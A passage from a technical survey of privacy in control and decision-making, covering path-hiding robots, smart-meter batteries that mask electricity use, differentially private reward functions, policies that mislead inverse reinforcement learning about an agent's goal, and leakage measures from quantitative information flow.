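Shi and colleagues say that their objective is not a sum because their observer cannot see the controls. Letting the observer see them would not be enough to make it a sum, because what the controls reveal would still depend on the policy. Suppose a robot that knows its own position turns left in one room and right in another that looks the same to the observer. An observer who knows the policy and sees the turn can tell which room the robot is in. In Molloy and Nair's setting, the controller has no private information that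 its choices could reveal, so the observer's beliefs about the path, given the measurements and controls, do not depend on the policy.

The entropy of the path then splits into steps:

H(path | measurements, controls) = Σ [ H(X_k | X_{k−1}, U_{k−1}) − I(X_k; Y_k | earlier record) ].

Here X_k is the state at step k, U_{k−1} is the control that led to it, and Y_k is the new measurement. A move can add uncertainty, and a measurement can remove some. In the three-state system, if the controller waits and then leaves, the first step adds nothing. The second adds 1 bit and its measurement removes 0.5, leaving 0.5 bits. If the controller leaves at once, the first step adds 1 bit and its measurement removes 0.5. The second step adds nothing, but its measurement removes another 0.25, leaving 0.25 bits. Deciding by a coin toss whether to leave would not help, because the observer would see the result.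 The 0.55 bits in the earlier table depend on hiding that decision.

Both terms depend only on the latest control and the current belief, which is the probability of each state given the record so far. The designer can therefore treat the belief as the state of a new MDP and use standard POMDP methods. Those methods work best when the cost is concave in the belief, because tangent planes then give a simple upper approximation with a known maximum error.

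Maximizing uncertainty usually produces costs that are not concave. Molloy and Nair avoid this by splitting the same total into steps in two ways. The sum above gives concave costs for an agent that wants to hide its path. For an agent that wants its path to be easy to reconstruct, perhaps to help it build a map, they work backward from the final state and add up the uncertainty about each earlier state given the next one.

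The measure covers the whole path at once, so it doesn't count the same uncertainty again at every step. Suppose an observer knows how far along a corridor a robot is, but not which of two parallel corridors it is walking down. After ten steps, there is still only 1 bit of uncertainty about the path, because the observer needs to find out which corridor it is only once. Adding up the uncertainty at each step would give 10 bits or more.

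To test the method, Molloy and Nair simulate an agent on a 4×4 grid that starts in a random cell and tries to be in the bottom-right corner after ten steps. Each attempted move fails with probability 0.2. The agent does not know where it started, and its only measurement is an unreliable count of the walls next to it. Each policy ran 5,000 times:

| The policy aims for | Runs that miss the goal | Smoother entropy | Observer gets the path wrong |
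|---|---|---|---|
| The goal only | 2.3% | 1.893 | 54.2% |
| The goal and uninformative measurements | 5.0% | 1.925 | 55.5% |
| The goal and a hidden path | 17.9% | 2.334 | 62.5% |
| The goal and a path that is easy to reconstruct | 18.2% | 1.701 | 49.5% |

(Molloy and Nair do not state the unit of entropy.) The second policy minimizes directed information, which is the sum of what the measurements reveal at each step. It gains little because it does not make the movements themselves less predictable. The third policy reduces what the measurements reveal and also makes the movements less predictable.

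Even so, hiding the path raises the share of runs that miss the goal by almost 16 percentage points, while raising the observer's error rate by only about 8. This is partly because the weighting values one unit of entropy as highly as certain arrival at the goal. A reward floor like the one Shi and colleagues use would have let the designer limit the failures directly. The approximation is also coarse, since it matches the true cost function only at the uniform belief over cells and at beliefs that put almost all the probability on one cell. A finer approximation might give a better policy.

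Hiding the robot's path does not necessarily hide its destination, just as making its route unpredictable does not. The third policy still reaches the goal in 82% of runs, so an observer who knows the policy starts with at most 0.68 bits of uncertainty about whether the robot will end there.

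## A household battery that hides electricity use

Like the client of Molloy and Nair's cloud service, a household with a smart meter wants to hide a whole sequence from someone with a complete record. The sequence is the household's electricity demand, and the record is the meter's frequent reports to the supplier. Shateri, Messina and colleagues (2020) point out in *Privacy-Cost Management in Smart Meters with Mutual Information-Based Reinforcement Learning* that these reports can reveal whether anyone is home and which appliances are running. Encryption hides the reports from eavesdroppers but not from the supplier, who is meant to read them.

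The meter measures only the power the household draws from the grid. With a rechargeable battery, the household can draw extra power and store it, or draw less and let the battery supply the rest. If X is the demand in one time step, Y the amount drawn from the grid and S the battery's charge, the charge at the next step is S + Y − X. The charge must stay between zero and the battery's capacity, so the controller cannot choose the readings freely.

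### The smallest battery

Li, Khisti and Mahajan (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy for Smart Metering Systems with a Rechargeable Battery*, judge a policy by its leakage rate, the mutual information between demand and readings divided by the number of steps. They also count the battery's initial charge as part of the secret, but this makes no difference in the long run. In their smallest example, demand is 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step, and the battery holds one unit. Without the battery, the reading equals the demand, so the meter leaks 1 bit per step.

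A battery can easily fail to reduce leakage. If the controller draws 1 whenever the battery is empty and 0 whenever it is full, each reading depends only on the charge and by itself reveals nothing about the current demand. But the next reading reveals the new charge, and the observer can work out the demand from the change in charge, so the leakage rate is still 1 bit.

The best policy tosses a fair coin whenever the battery leaves it a choice:

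| Demand | Charge | Amount drawn | Next charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 1, by coin toss | Same as the amount drawn |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 or 1, by coin toss | Same as the amount drawn |

Readings of 0 and 1 are equally common, so each reading has 1 bit of entropy. In half of all steps the coin determines the reading, and in the other half the demand and the charge do. The leak is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits per step.

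Li and colleagues get the same number from a general formula, H(S − X) − H(S). The charge S is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so H(S) is 1 bit. The difference S − X is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so H(S − X) is 1.5 bits and the formula gives 0.5 bits. Varodayan and Khisti had proposed the coin-toss policy in 2011 and estimated its leakage numerically. Li and colleagues prove that no policy leaks less, even if it uses the entire past.

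The policy works because the readings never reveal the battery's next charge. After a reading of 1, for example, the battery is equally likely to be empty or full. It is empty if it was already empty and the household needed power. Otherwise, the coin came up 1 and the battery is now full.

An observer who guesses that demand equals the current reading is wrong 25% of the time. A single reading provides 0.19 bits about the current demand, and the rest of the 0.5 bits comes from combining readings from different steps. By Fano's inequality, even an observer with the complete record gets at least 11% of the demands wrong in the long run.

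### An MDP whose state is a belief

Real electricity demand is correlated over time, since an oven that is on now will probably still be on a minute from now. Li and colleagues therefore also model demand as a Markov chain. They turn the search for the best policy into an MDP in three steps.

First, they show that the controller can ignore old demands. It needs only the current demand, the current charge and the past readings. The total leak is then a sum with one term per step,

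Σ I(X_t, S_t; Y_t | earlier readings).

Second, the past readings matter only through the observer's belief π, which gives a probability to each combination of current demand and charge. The controller sees the same readings as the observer, so it can calculate this belief.

Third, like Molloy and Nair, they treat the belief as the state of a new MDP. An action in this MDP is a complete rule a(y | x, s), which gives the probability of drawing y for every possible demand and charge. The cost of the action is I(a; π), the mutual information between the reading and the pair (X, S) under that rule and belief. Bayes' theorem then gives the next belief. The lowest leakage rate J satisfies

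J + v(π) = min over a of [ I(a; π) + Σ P(y) v(π_y) ],

where π_y is the belief after reading y, and v(π) measures how much a starting belief adds to or subtracts from the future leak. (A solution exists only under certain technical conditions.)

Unlike the leak that Shi and colleagues study, this one is a sum of step costs, because each action is a rule that specifies what the controller would have done under every other demand and charge. This makes the problem much larger, since there are infinitely many beliefs and infinitely many rules. Li and colleagues suggest solving it approximately with POMDP methods, which work because v is concave.

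Venkitasubramaniam (2013), in *Privacy in stochastic control*, had already studied a broader problem, in which an observer sees the outputs of any controller and the designer must trade privacy against performance. He measures privacy by equivocation, the conditional entropy of the hidden states given what the observer sees. For a battery, maximizing equivocation is equivalent to minimizing leakage, since the controller cannot affect demand. The general problem becomes a POMDP with rewards that depend on beliefs. His companion paper, *Decision making under privacy restrictions* (2013), illustrates it with two states. For the general case, he uses greedy policies, which maximize only the immediate reward, to show how much privacy is achievable, and a calculation from data compression theory to set an upper limit for any policy.

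### Reporting an invented demand

Li and colleagues solve their problem exactly when demand is independent from one step to the next. The controller looks only at the difference w = s − x and draws y with probability

P(y) θ(y + w) / ξ(w),

where P is the distribution of demand, θ is the best distribution for the charge, and ξ is the resulting distribution of w. By Bayes' theorem, this is the probability that demand was y, given only that charge minus demand was w. In effect, the controller forgets the true demand, invents another that fits the same difference, and draws that amount. In the smallest example, a difference of zero could mean that demand and charge were both 0 or both 1, so the controller picks one of these at random.

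The readings therefore have exactly the same distribution as genuine demand. The controller never draws more than the household's maximum demand, even if the grid allows it, because an unusually large draw would suggest that the battery was low and demand was high.

The leak also depends on θ. In the smallest example, such a policy would leak 0.77 bits per step if it kept the battery empty 90% of the time. For larger batteries, the best θ gives more probability to middle charge levels, where the controller can either charge or discharge. Li and colleagues consider a house with six identical devices, each on half of the time. Its demand has 2.33 bits of entropy per step, all of which the meter would leak without a battery. A battery that can run five devices for one step cuts the leak to 0.46 bits, and one that can run all six cuts it to 0.38. If demand is instead spread evenly over a continuous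 range, a battery B times as large as the maximum demand (for B of at least 2) can keep the leak to at most 0.72/B bits, so doubling the battery halves this bound.

### When the observer also gives commands

In these models, the observer only watches. Leakage is harder to define when the observer also influences the household, as could happen if a company ran a shared battery for several homes or a cloud service controlled the heating.

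Suppose the service turns a heater on or off each hour by tossing a fair coin, the room becomes warm or cold accordingly, and the client reports the temperature. The mutual information between the temperatures and the service's records is 1 bit per hour. But the service learns nothing new from the reports, because it already knows its own commands.

Tanaka, Skoglund and colleagues (2017), in *Directed Information as Privacy Measure in Cloud-based Control*, use a measure that is zero in this example. They add up

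I(X₁ … X_t; Y_t | earlier reports and commands)

over the time steps, where X is the client's private state and Y is what it reports. Each term measures what a new report adds to the service's knowledge of the states so far. This is a form of directed information, which follows the order of events instead of comparing two complete records.

Tanaka and colleagues derive the measure from four assumptions:

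- The loss of privacy is the improvement in the observer's best prediction of the secret.
- Describing the secret in an equivalent way does not change the loss.
- Past reports and commands are already public.
- The total loss is the sum of the losses at each step.

The first two assumptions already single out mutual information as the measure when the secret has at least three possible values, and the others extend it to a system with feedback. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that other reasonable assumptions might lead to a different measure.

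In one example, a navigation service guides a client to a destination 15 units away in 40 steps, and the client adds noise to its reported position. With a strict limit on the control cost, the client leaks 71.5 bits in total. If the cost is allowed to be 29% higher, the leakage falls to 15.4 bits.

In *Bidirectional Information Flow and the Roles of Privacy Masks in Cloud-Based Control*, Pedram, Tanaka and Hale (2019) return to ordinary mutual information because, they argue, a service can also violate privacy by inferring the client's state from the commands it sends. Mutual information equals the directed information from the client to the service plus that from the service to the client. Adding noise to the client's reports lowers the first term but raises the second, because the service's commands become more erratic and account for more of the client's movement.

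Adding noise to the reports can therefore reduce privacy. In one example from Pedram and colleagues, the service tries to correct the client's whole deviation at every step. By their formulas, the total leak is lowest, at 1.19 bits per step, when the variance of the reporting noise is 0.88 times that of the other disturbances. Raising this ratio to ten cuts the leak through the reports from 0.73 to 0.23 bits per step but increases the total to 1.96.

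Directed information suits a client who wants to limit what it gives away, while mutual information is better for one who cares about all the information the service ends up with. For the household battery the two measures are equal, because demand does not respond to the readings. They could differ if the supplier changed its prices in response to the readings and the household then changed its demand.

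### Tests on data from real homes

The dynamic program of Li and colleagues requires a known model of demand and ignores the price of electricity. Shateri and colleagues instead train a controller by reinforcement learning on household data. A neural network estimates the leak, and the controller's reward weighs this estimate against cost.

The flatness of the load is a poor measure of privacy. A controller that always draws 0.7 + 0.2X, where X is the demand, produces fairly flat readings, but anyone who learns those two numbers can recover the demand exactly.

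*Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* (Zhang and Mustafa, 2026) compares both kinds of controller with a new one that uses the battery to imitate appliances. The new controller chooses from ten recorded patterns, such as those of a kettle or a toaster, and replays them by charging or discharging the battery. During training, it earns a reward for making the original load hard for a neural network to reconstruct from the readings.

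The main test uses an 8 kWh battery and one day of minute-by-minute data from a British home. Six attack programs, which Zhang and Mustafa trained on readings without a battery, try to identify when four appliances are on and how much power they use. The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how well an attacker detects that an appliance is on. Costs in the table are relative to having no battery.

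| Controller | Increase in attackers' power error | Reduction in F1 | Energy cost | Battery wear | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19% | 7% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Fixed rules | 32% | 25% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Trained for flat readings | 74% | 70% | −0.69 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| Trained for low mutual information | 94% | 73% | −0.48 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Trained to imitate appliances | 107% | 79% | −1.22 | 0.46 | −0.76 |

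Energy costs are negative for the trained controllers because they discharge the battery more when electricity is expensive. The simulation probably overstates the savings because it assumes that the battery loses no energy and starts each day half full. The cost formula does not charge for ending the day with less, so a controller could use up to 3.2 kWh of the initial charge for free. Zhang and Mustafa trained the imitating controller for privacy alone in this test, so its savings are a side effect.

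One of the strongest attackers is BERT4NILM, a transformer network. Against the imitating controller, its results were:

| Appliance | F1 without battery | F1 with battery | Power error without battery (watts) | Power error with battery (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge-freezer | 0.84 | 0.05 | 31 | 83 |
| Kettle | 0.97 | 0.25 | 56 | 337 |
| Microwave | 0.52 | 0.18 | 165 | 194 |
| Toaster | 0.76 | 0.20 | 122 | 262 |

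The protection depends heavily on the battery's capacity. With a 2 kWh battery, F1 fell by only 33% on average, but increasing the capacity from 8 to 12 kWh barely helped. Without retraining, the controller reduced F1 by 32% to 94% on other days and in other British homes.

These attackers had not trained on readings from a house with such a battery. A more determined attacker could install the same system, record its readings and train on them, or search the meter data for the ten patterns and subtract them. Zhang and Mustafa leave adaptive attackers for future work. Their comparison therefore gives little evidence about which controller would do best against an informed observer, the kind Li and colleagues assume in their leakage rate.

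## Hiding a reward function by noise or by misdirection

An agent may want to hide its goal, which an MDP expresses as a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. An observer who learns the reward function can predict what the agent will do even in situations it has not yet faced. To prevent this, the designer can add noise to the rewards before choosing a policy, or choose a policy that leads the observer to infer the wrong rewards.

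### Inferring rewards from behavior

The standard attack is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The observer knows the states and transition probabilities and watches what the agent does. It assumes the agent is good at maximizing some reward function and searches for rewards that would make this behavior optimal.

Suppose a robot can be in room 0 or room 1. At each step it can stay or switch rooms, and it always goes to room 1 and stays there. If the reward depends only on the room, the observer can infer that room 1 is worth at least as much as room 0. Room 1 might be worth 5 and room 0 −1, or 2 and 1, or both might be worth zero, since every policy is then optimal. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) therefore needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit.

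*How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2021) uses a linear program to look for small rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a large margin. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) considers observers that instead use maximum-entropy IRL or apprenticeship learning. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Apprenticeship learning adjusts the rewards until an agent pursuing them would encounter chosen features of the environment as often as the observed agent does.

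### Adding noise before planning

Differential privacy limits how much any output can depend on one protected input. Let M be a random procedure, such as adding noise, and call two inputs R and R′ adjacent if they differ by no more than the designer wants to hide. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every adjacent pair and every set S of outputs,

P(M(R) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(R′) ∈ S) + δ.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no output can be more than 2.72 times as likely under R as under R′. A positive δ allows rare outputs that reveal more. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

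Benvenuti, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes*, apply this definition to rewards. They write the reward function as a list with one entry for each combination of state and action. Two lists are adjacent if they differ in a single entry by at most b. The agent adds independent Gaussian noise to every entry, with standard deviation

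σ = (b/2ε) · (q + √(q² + 2ε)),

where q is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. It then finds the best policy for the noisy rewards and follows it.

Planning cannot weaken the protection, because differential privacy survives any later processing. Suppose f turns a noisy list into a policy, and B is any set of policies. The policy is in B exactly when the noisy list is in the set of lists that f maps into B, and the definition already limits the probability of that set. The same reasoning applies to the path the agent takes and to anything an observer infers from it, including by future forms of IRL. By the data-processing inequality, later processing cannot increase KL divergence either. However, the guarantee holds only if the true rewards are not used again. An agent that noticed it was earning little and corrected its policy would lose the guarantee.

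### A two-state example

Benvenuti and colleagues test the method on a model with two states, 0 and 1. Action a keeps the agent where it is and action b moves it to the other state. (In their version either action can fail, but here both always work.) Staying in state 1 earns 5 and everything else earns −1, so the list of rewards for (0, a), (0, b), (1, a) and (1, b) is

(−1, −1, 5, −1).

With their settings of ε = 1, δ = 0.1 and b = 2, q is 1.28 and σ is 3.19. If the noise is (1.1, −3.4, −0.8, 4.0), the agent plans with the rewards (0.1, −4.4, 4.2, 3.0) and still settles in state 1. If the noise is (3.6, −1.2, −2.9, 0.8), it plans with (2.6, −2.2, 2.1, −0.2) and stays in state 0, where its true reward is −1 per step. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward settles in state 1 for about 87% of noise draws, so its average reward falls from 5 to about 4.2.

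This noise hides the size of a reward much better than it hides the goal. Suppose an observer sees the noisy list and wants to know whether the reward for staying in state 1 is 5 or 3, which are equally likely. The two possible lists are adjacent, and the observer's best guess is right only 62% of the time. If the observer instead wants to know which state is worth staying in, the two possible lists differ by 6 in each of two entries, far more than adjacency allows, and the best guess is right 91% of the time. An observer who sees only where the agent settles does almost as well.

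The designer could define adjacency broadly enough to cover a swap of the two goals. σ would then rise to 13.5 for the same ε and δ. The observer's success rate would fall to 62%, but the agent would settle in the right state in only about half of the draws.

### Why the loss can be small

In another test, two agents on a 4×4 grid earn 5 when both stay in the same corner at the same time, and −1 otherwise. At ε = 1.3, noise reduced their total discounted reward by an average of 5% and added 0.016% to the computation needed for planning. At ε = 0.1, the loss was 108%, which is possible because rewards can be negative. When Benvenuti and colleagues raised the goal reward from 5 to 50, the loss at ε = 0.1 fell to 1.5%.

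They present such results as a sign that privacy and performance are compatible, but the loss in performance is small because the noise leaves the most conspicuous part of the secret reward function intact. The reward of 50 is so much larger than the others that the agents still go to the goal, where anyone watching can see them.

Benvenuti and colleagues also give designers a formula for the chance that the goal still has the highest reward after noise is added. For a reward of 5 and ε = 1, it gives 0.9961. This is an upper limit that compares the goal with only one other entry. Each agent's list has 1,280 entries, which brings the chance closer to two-thirds. (Both figures assume b = 1, which matches the paper's numbers better than the stated b = 2.) The agents can still reach the goal in many of the remaining cases, since one inflated reward matters little unless they can collect it repeatedly.

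In a team, each agent can add noise to its own rewards, or a trusted coordinator can combine the true rewards and add noise to the result. The first method works better here, although other work on privacy usually favors adding noise at the end. One agent's reward appears in the joint list of rewards once for every combination of actions the others might take, so changing it changes many entries. For ten agents with ε = 1, Benvenuti and colleagues calculate a σ of 66,174 for the coordinator, compared with 2.524 when each agent adds its own noise. They overstate the difference because their formula adds up the changes in the joint list, while Gaussian noise only has to cover the Euclidean length of those changes. Using that length would give the coordinator a σ of about 129, still far more than 2.524.

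### Other things a private MDP can protect

Researchers also use differential privacy to protect other parts of an MDP or the data behind it. They keep the same definition of differential privacy but change what counts as adjacent.

| What is private | Adjacent inputs | Source of randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | One reward differs by at most b | Gaussian noise on every reward |
| Transition probabilities or a policy | Two entries of a probability vector differ, by at most b in total | A random probability vector near the true one |
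| A path that the agent shares | The paths differ in at most k positions | A random path near the true one |
| Users' training data | One user's data differ | Noise on the learner's statistics or on each user's report |

Adding Gaussian noise to probabilities can make them negative or stop them from summing to 1. *The Dirichlet Mechanism for Differential Privacy on the Unit Simplex* (Gohari, Wu and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by drawing a random vector from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces only valid probability vectors. The random vector's average is the true vector, and an entry with true value p has variance p(1 − p)/(k + 1), where the designer chooses k. With k = 24, the entry for a true probability of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.1.

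Gohari and colleagues suggest using the mechanism to protect policies, but leave the loss of reward to future work. In their example, k = 24 gives ε = 1.18 and δ = 0.05 for the average of 100 experts' forecasts. Most of this protection comes from the averaging, since one expert can barely change the result. By their formula, the same noise on a single forecast would give an ε above 80, which is practically no protection.

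An MDP's transition probabilities do not benefit from such averaging. Gohari, Hale and Topcu (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Policy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes*, apply the mechanism to each transition vector separately and then plan with the noisy model. In their example, a company is deciding which of four startups to buy, and its choice could reveal its market research to competitors. For strong privacy, the company would need either a much smaller k, which means much more noise, or a narrow definition of adjacency.

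In tests on this problem and on a random MDP with 20 states, the "cost of privacy" fell as k increased. This cost is the gap between the reward the noisy model predicts for a policy and the policy's actual expected reward, so a policy could match the prediction and still earn far less than the best policy. Benvenuti and colleagues instead compare the policy's reward with that of the best policy.

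Sometimes the agent has to share its path, as when a car reports its route to a traffic service. In *Differential Privacy for Symbolic Systems with Application to Markov Chains*, Chen, Leahy and colleagues (2022) treat the path as a word with one letter for each location. The distance between two words of equal length is the number of positions where they differ, so "cart" and "cost" are at distance 2. The car reports a random word that is likely to be close to the true one.

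Chen and colleagues build on the exponential mechanism, which in its standard form gives a word at distance d a probability proportional to exp(−εd/2k). This can add a lot of noise. On a grid of 25 cells with ε = 1 and k = 3, each reported location would be correct only about 5% of the time if every word were allowed. They also develop a version that reports only routes the car could have taken, which leaves fewer alternatives at each step.

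The noise changes the report but not the car's movements, so it offers no protection from someone watching at the roadside. It also doesn't affect the car's performance unless somebody relies on the report. Chen, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Privacy in Cooperative Multiagent Planning*, study teams whose members choose their actions using one another's noisy locations. When the policies ignored the noise, the team's performance fell by about 86%. The researchers then designed policies with low total correlation, which for two agents is the mutual information between their behavior. This made each agent depend less on what the others were doing, and performance fell by only 3%.

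A system that learns from many people, such as a recommender, may have to protect each person's data instead. In *Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees* (2020), Vietri and colleagues use joint differential privacy, under which one user's data can have little effect on recommendations to everyone else. A trusted server adds noise to its counts of visits and rewards. Privacy increases regret, the reward lost during learning compared with using the best policy from the start, but this increase grows more slowly than the regret that any learner incurs. Qiao and Wang later reduced total regret to nearly the lowest possible without privacy, provided there are enough users.

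With local differential privacy, users add noise to their data before sending it, so they need not trust the server. But Garcelon and colleagues proved in *Local Differential Privacy for Regret Minimization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that local privacy multiplies the regret instead of adding a smaller term. Their algorithm's regret after K users grows as √K/ε, so halving ε doubles the regret.

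### Testing private policies with IRL

Prakash and colleagues tested whether policies trained with differential privacy hide their rewards. They used 24 small grid worlds in which an agent must reach a goal. They trained policies with eight private algorithms at eight values of ε from 0.1 to 10, and without noise. They gave an attacker each policy and the model of the environment, and compared the rewards the attacker reconstructed by IRL with the true ones.

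The attacker's error did not depend on ε and was about the same without noise. Prakash and colleagues conclude that privacy for the policy does not provide privacy for the rewards. Policies from deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action, protected the rewards best, and those from value iteration, a standard planning method, protected them worst.

This is consistent with the definition of differential privacy. In these tests, two reward functions counted as adjacent if the Euclidean distance between them was at most 1, but the attacker tried to recover the overall pattern of rewards. As in the two-state example, noise can hide a small change in a reward without hiding the goal.

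The measurements may also be unreliable. IRL is inaccurate even without noise, because many reward functions explain the same policy. If most of the attacker's error came from this ambiguity, noise would have had little visible effect. The reconstructed maps show some of the obstacles and rewarding areas, but are poor in regions the agent had no reason to visit. Repeated runs gave almost identical reconstructions, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁹. Prakash and colleagues fixed the random seed, so the repetitions may have reused the same noise.

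A more basic problem with the value-iteration method is that its noise may have been too weak for the stated ε. Prakash and colleagues based the noise on an argument that changing the rewards by 1 changes the value of a policy by at most about 1.05. But an agent that can remain in a state forever collects the change at every step, which adds up to 100 with their discount factor of 0.99. We can therefore learn little from the method's poor protection about how well a correctly calibrated method would work.

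### Leading the observer to a false goal

Kim and colleagues choose a policy that leads IRL to the wrong conclusion. They define three kinds of deception. Diversionary deception makes the observer infer any false goal, targeted deception makes it infer a particular false goal, and equivocal deception makes a true and a false goal look equally likely.

IRL learns from how often the agent takes each action in each state, so Kim and colleagues work with occupancy measures, as in the problem of the agent that departs from its assigned policy. (Here later visits count for less, because of discounting.) Let x be the occupancy measure of the policy, x* that of the policy with the highest reward, and x̂ one that would suggest the chosen false goal. The agent maximizes its expected reward plus one of these terms:

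- **Diversionary:** β Σ (x − x*)², which rewards departures from the best policy.
- **Targeted:** −β Σ (x − x̂)², which penalizes departures from the false pattern.
- **Equivocal:** −β (visits to true goals − visits to false goals)².

The sums run over all states and actions, and a larger β puts more weight on deception. The agent must also visit its true goals a minimum number of times. The targeted and equivocal problems are convex, so the agent can solve them efficiently. The diversionary problem maximizes a convex function, so it may have several local maxima.

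The loss of reward is limited because the best policy remains available in each problem. In the diversionary problem, the extra term is zero at x*. A deceptive policy is chosen only if its extra term makes up for the reward it gives up, so its loss is at most β Σ (x − x*)². For equivocal deception, the loss is at most β times the squared difference between visits to true and false goals under the best policy, so deception loses no reward if that policy already visits both equally often.

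Kim and colleagues test the method on a computer network with five agents, some real and some decoys. Each agent can be in a normal, targeted, exploited or breached state, and can wait, defend or reset. The observer uses IRL to work out which agent is real, then attacks it. The table gives results for a network with one real agent and an observer that uses deep IRL, which represents the reward function with a neural network. Without deception, this observer found the real agent in at least 99 of 100 runs.

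| Deception | β | Runs in which the observer chose the real agent | Share of the best reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversionary | 0.4 | 0 of 100 | 98.04% |
| Targeted | 0.02 | 0 of 100 | 99.95% |
| Equivocal | 50 | 36 of 100 | 99.99% |

Under targeted deception, the observer chose the intended decoy every time. Under equivocal deception, it chose the intended decoy in the other 64 runs.

Putting more weight on deception did not always mislead the observer more. With diversionary deception at β = 0.9, the observer found the real agent in 42 runs, about twice as often as random guessing would. The added term rewards any departure from the best policy, whether or not that departure misleads IRL. A designer would have to test different values of β against the likely attackers, because the theory bounds only the loss of reward.

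The losses are small partly because Kim and colleagues set a decoy's reward at only 1% of what a real agent earns in the same situation. If all five agents behaved alike, the four decoys would contribute less than 4% of the total reward, so changing their behavior can reduce the total only slightly. A single robot with no decoys would have to mislead the observer with its own movements, and could lose much more reward.

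### Observers who know the method

Differential privacy holds even if an observer knows σ, the planning algorithm and the resulting policy, as long as the true rewards and the noise remain hidden. The guarantee covers only adjacent reward functions, and it weakens if the agent plans repeatedly with fresh noise, because an observer can average the noise out.

The protection can look better than this, depending on the attacker used to test it. In another simulation by Benvenuti and colleagues, a high-speed vehicle uses noisy rewards to choose waypoints until it is within 80 km of its destination. The observer predicts the destination by extrapolating the vehicle's motion. Without noise, it succeeded when the vehicle was 101.5 km away; with ε = 0.2, the vehicle got 54 km closer before the observer succeeded. But this observer ignores the waypoints. An observer that knew the method could use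 the whole route to estimate the noisy rewards, leaving the formal guarantee as the only protection it could not get around.

Kim and colleagues offer no such guarantee, and they leave the case of observers who expect deception to future work. Their targeted deception would be especially vulnerable to such observers. An observer who knew that the system always promotes a decoy could rule out the agent that looks most important. The observer could also calculate the policy the system would use for each possible choice of real agent and decoy, and see which one matched the observed behavior.

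Equivocal deception could work better against an informed observer, because the observer's two leading candidates include the real agent. If the real agent and the decoy behaved identically, the observer could only guess between them. Equal numbers of visits do not guarantee identical behavior, since the agents might still take different actions or visit their goals at different times. The system could also choose at random which agent to make look important, sometimes choosing the real one, so that looking important would no longer prove that an agent was a decoy.

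## How the choice of leakage measure changes the verdict

The agents in the earlier sections limit different quantities, such as the KL divergence of a drone's path, the conditional entropy of a robot's last state, or the ε of a noisy reward function. Which of two systems leaks more can depend on the measure used. Quantitative information flow, the theory of how much a system's output reveals about a secret, helps to explain why. Computer scientists developed it for programs that take a secret input, such as a password, and produce an output that an attacker can see.

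*Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Aarhus University, proposes that any leakage measure should be zero when the output does not depend on the secret, and that larger values should mean a greater threat. Mutual information meets the first condition but can fail the second.

### Three programs

*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) shows this failure with two programs whose secret X is a random 64-bit number. The all-or-nothing program outputs X if it is a multiple of 8, and 1 otherwise. The nine-bit program always outputs the last nine bits of X.

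Both programs are deterministic, so the mutual information between secret and output equals the entropy of the output. For the all-or-nothing program, this is

(1/8) × 64 + (7/8) × log₂(8/7) = 8.17 bits.

The nine-bit program leaks 9 bits, so by this measure it is slightly worse than the all-or-nothing program. But an attacker who sees the output of the all-or-nothing program learns the whole secret one time in eight, while the nine-bit program leaves 2⁵⁵ equally likely possibilities, so a correct guess is practically impossible.

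Fano's inequality does not fix the problem, because it only implies that the attacker's guess is wrong at least 86% of the time for the all-or-nothing program and 85% for the nine-bit program. The true error rates are 87.5% and almost exactly 100%.

Smith therefore starts from the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try, which he calls vulnerability. Let V(X) be this chance before the attacker sees the output and V(X | Y) the average chance afterward. The min-entropy leakage is

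log₂( V(X | Y) / V(X) ) bits.

Min-entropy leakage is named after min-entropy, log₂(1/V(X)), where V(X) is the chance of guessing the secret X in one try. The all-or-nothing program raises this chance from 1/2⁶⁴ to 1/8, a leak of 61 bits, while the nine-bit program raises it to 1/2⁵⁵, a leak of 9 bits.

Smith also considers a program that outputs all but the last three bits of X, called the 61-bit program here.

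| Program | Mutual information (bits) | Average number of guesses still needed | Chance of success in one guess | Chance of success in eight guesses | Min-entropy leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 8.17 | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 1/8 | 1/8 | 61 |
| Nine-bit | 9 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1/2⁵⁵ | 1/2⁵² | 9 |
| 61-bit | 61 | 4.5 | 1/8 | 1 | 61 |

The average number of guesses is even more misleading than mutual information. It makes the all-or-nothing program look about 400 times as safe as the nine-bit one, because the seven runs in eight that reveal almost nothing dominate the average.

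Min-entropy leakage also fails to distinguish some threats, since it is the same for the all-or-nothing and 61-bit programs. The all-or-nothing program sometimes reveals X completely, and the attacker knows when it has. The 61-bit program never reveals X completely but always narrows it to eight possibilities.

### Attackers with different aims

*Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) lets the designer describe what the attacker wants with a gain function g(w, x), which gives the value, from 0 to 1, of guessing w when the secret is x. The g-leakage is the logarithm of the ratio of the attacker's best expected gain after seeing the output to the best expected gain before. If only an exact guess counts, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage. Other gain functions reward an attacker for guessing part of the secret, coming close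 to it, or finding it within a certain number of tries.

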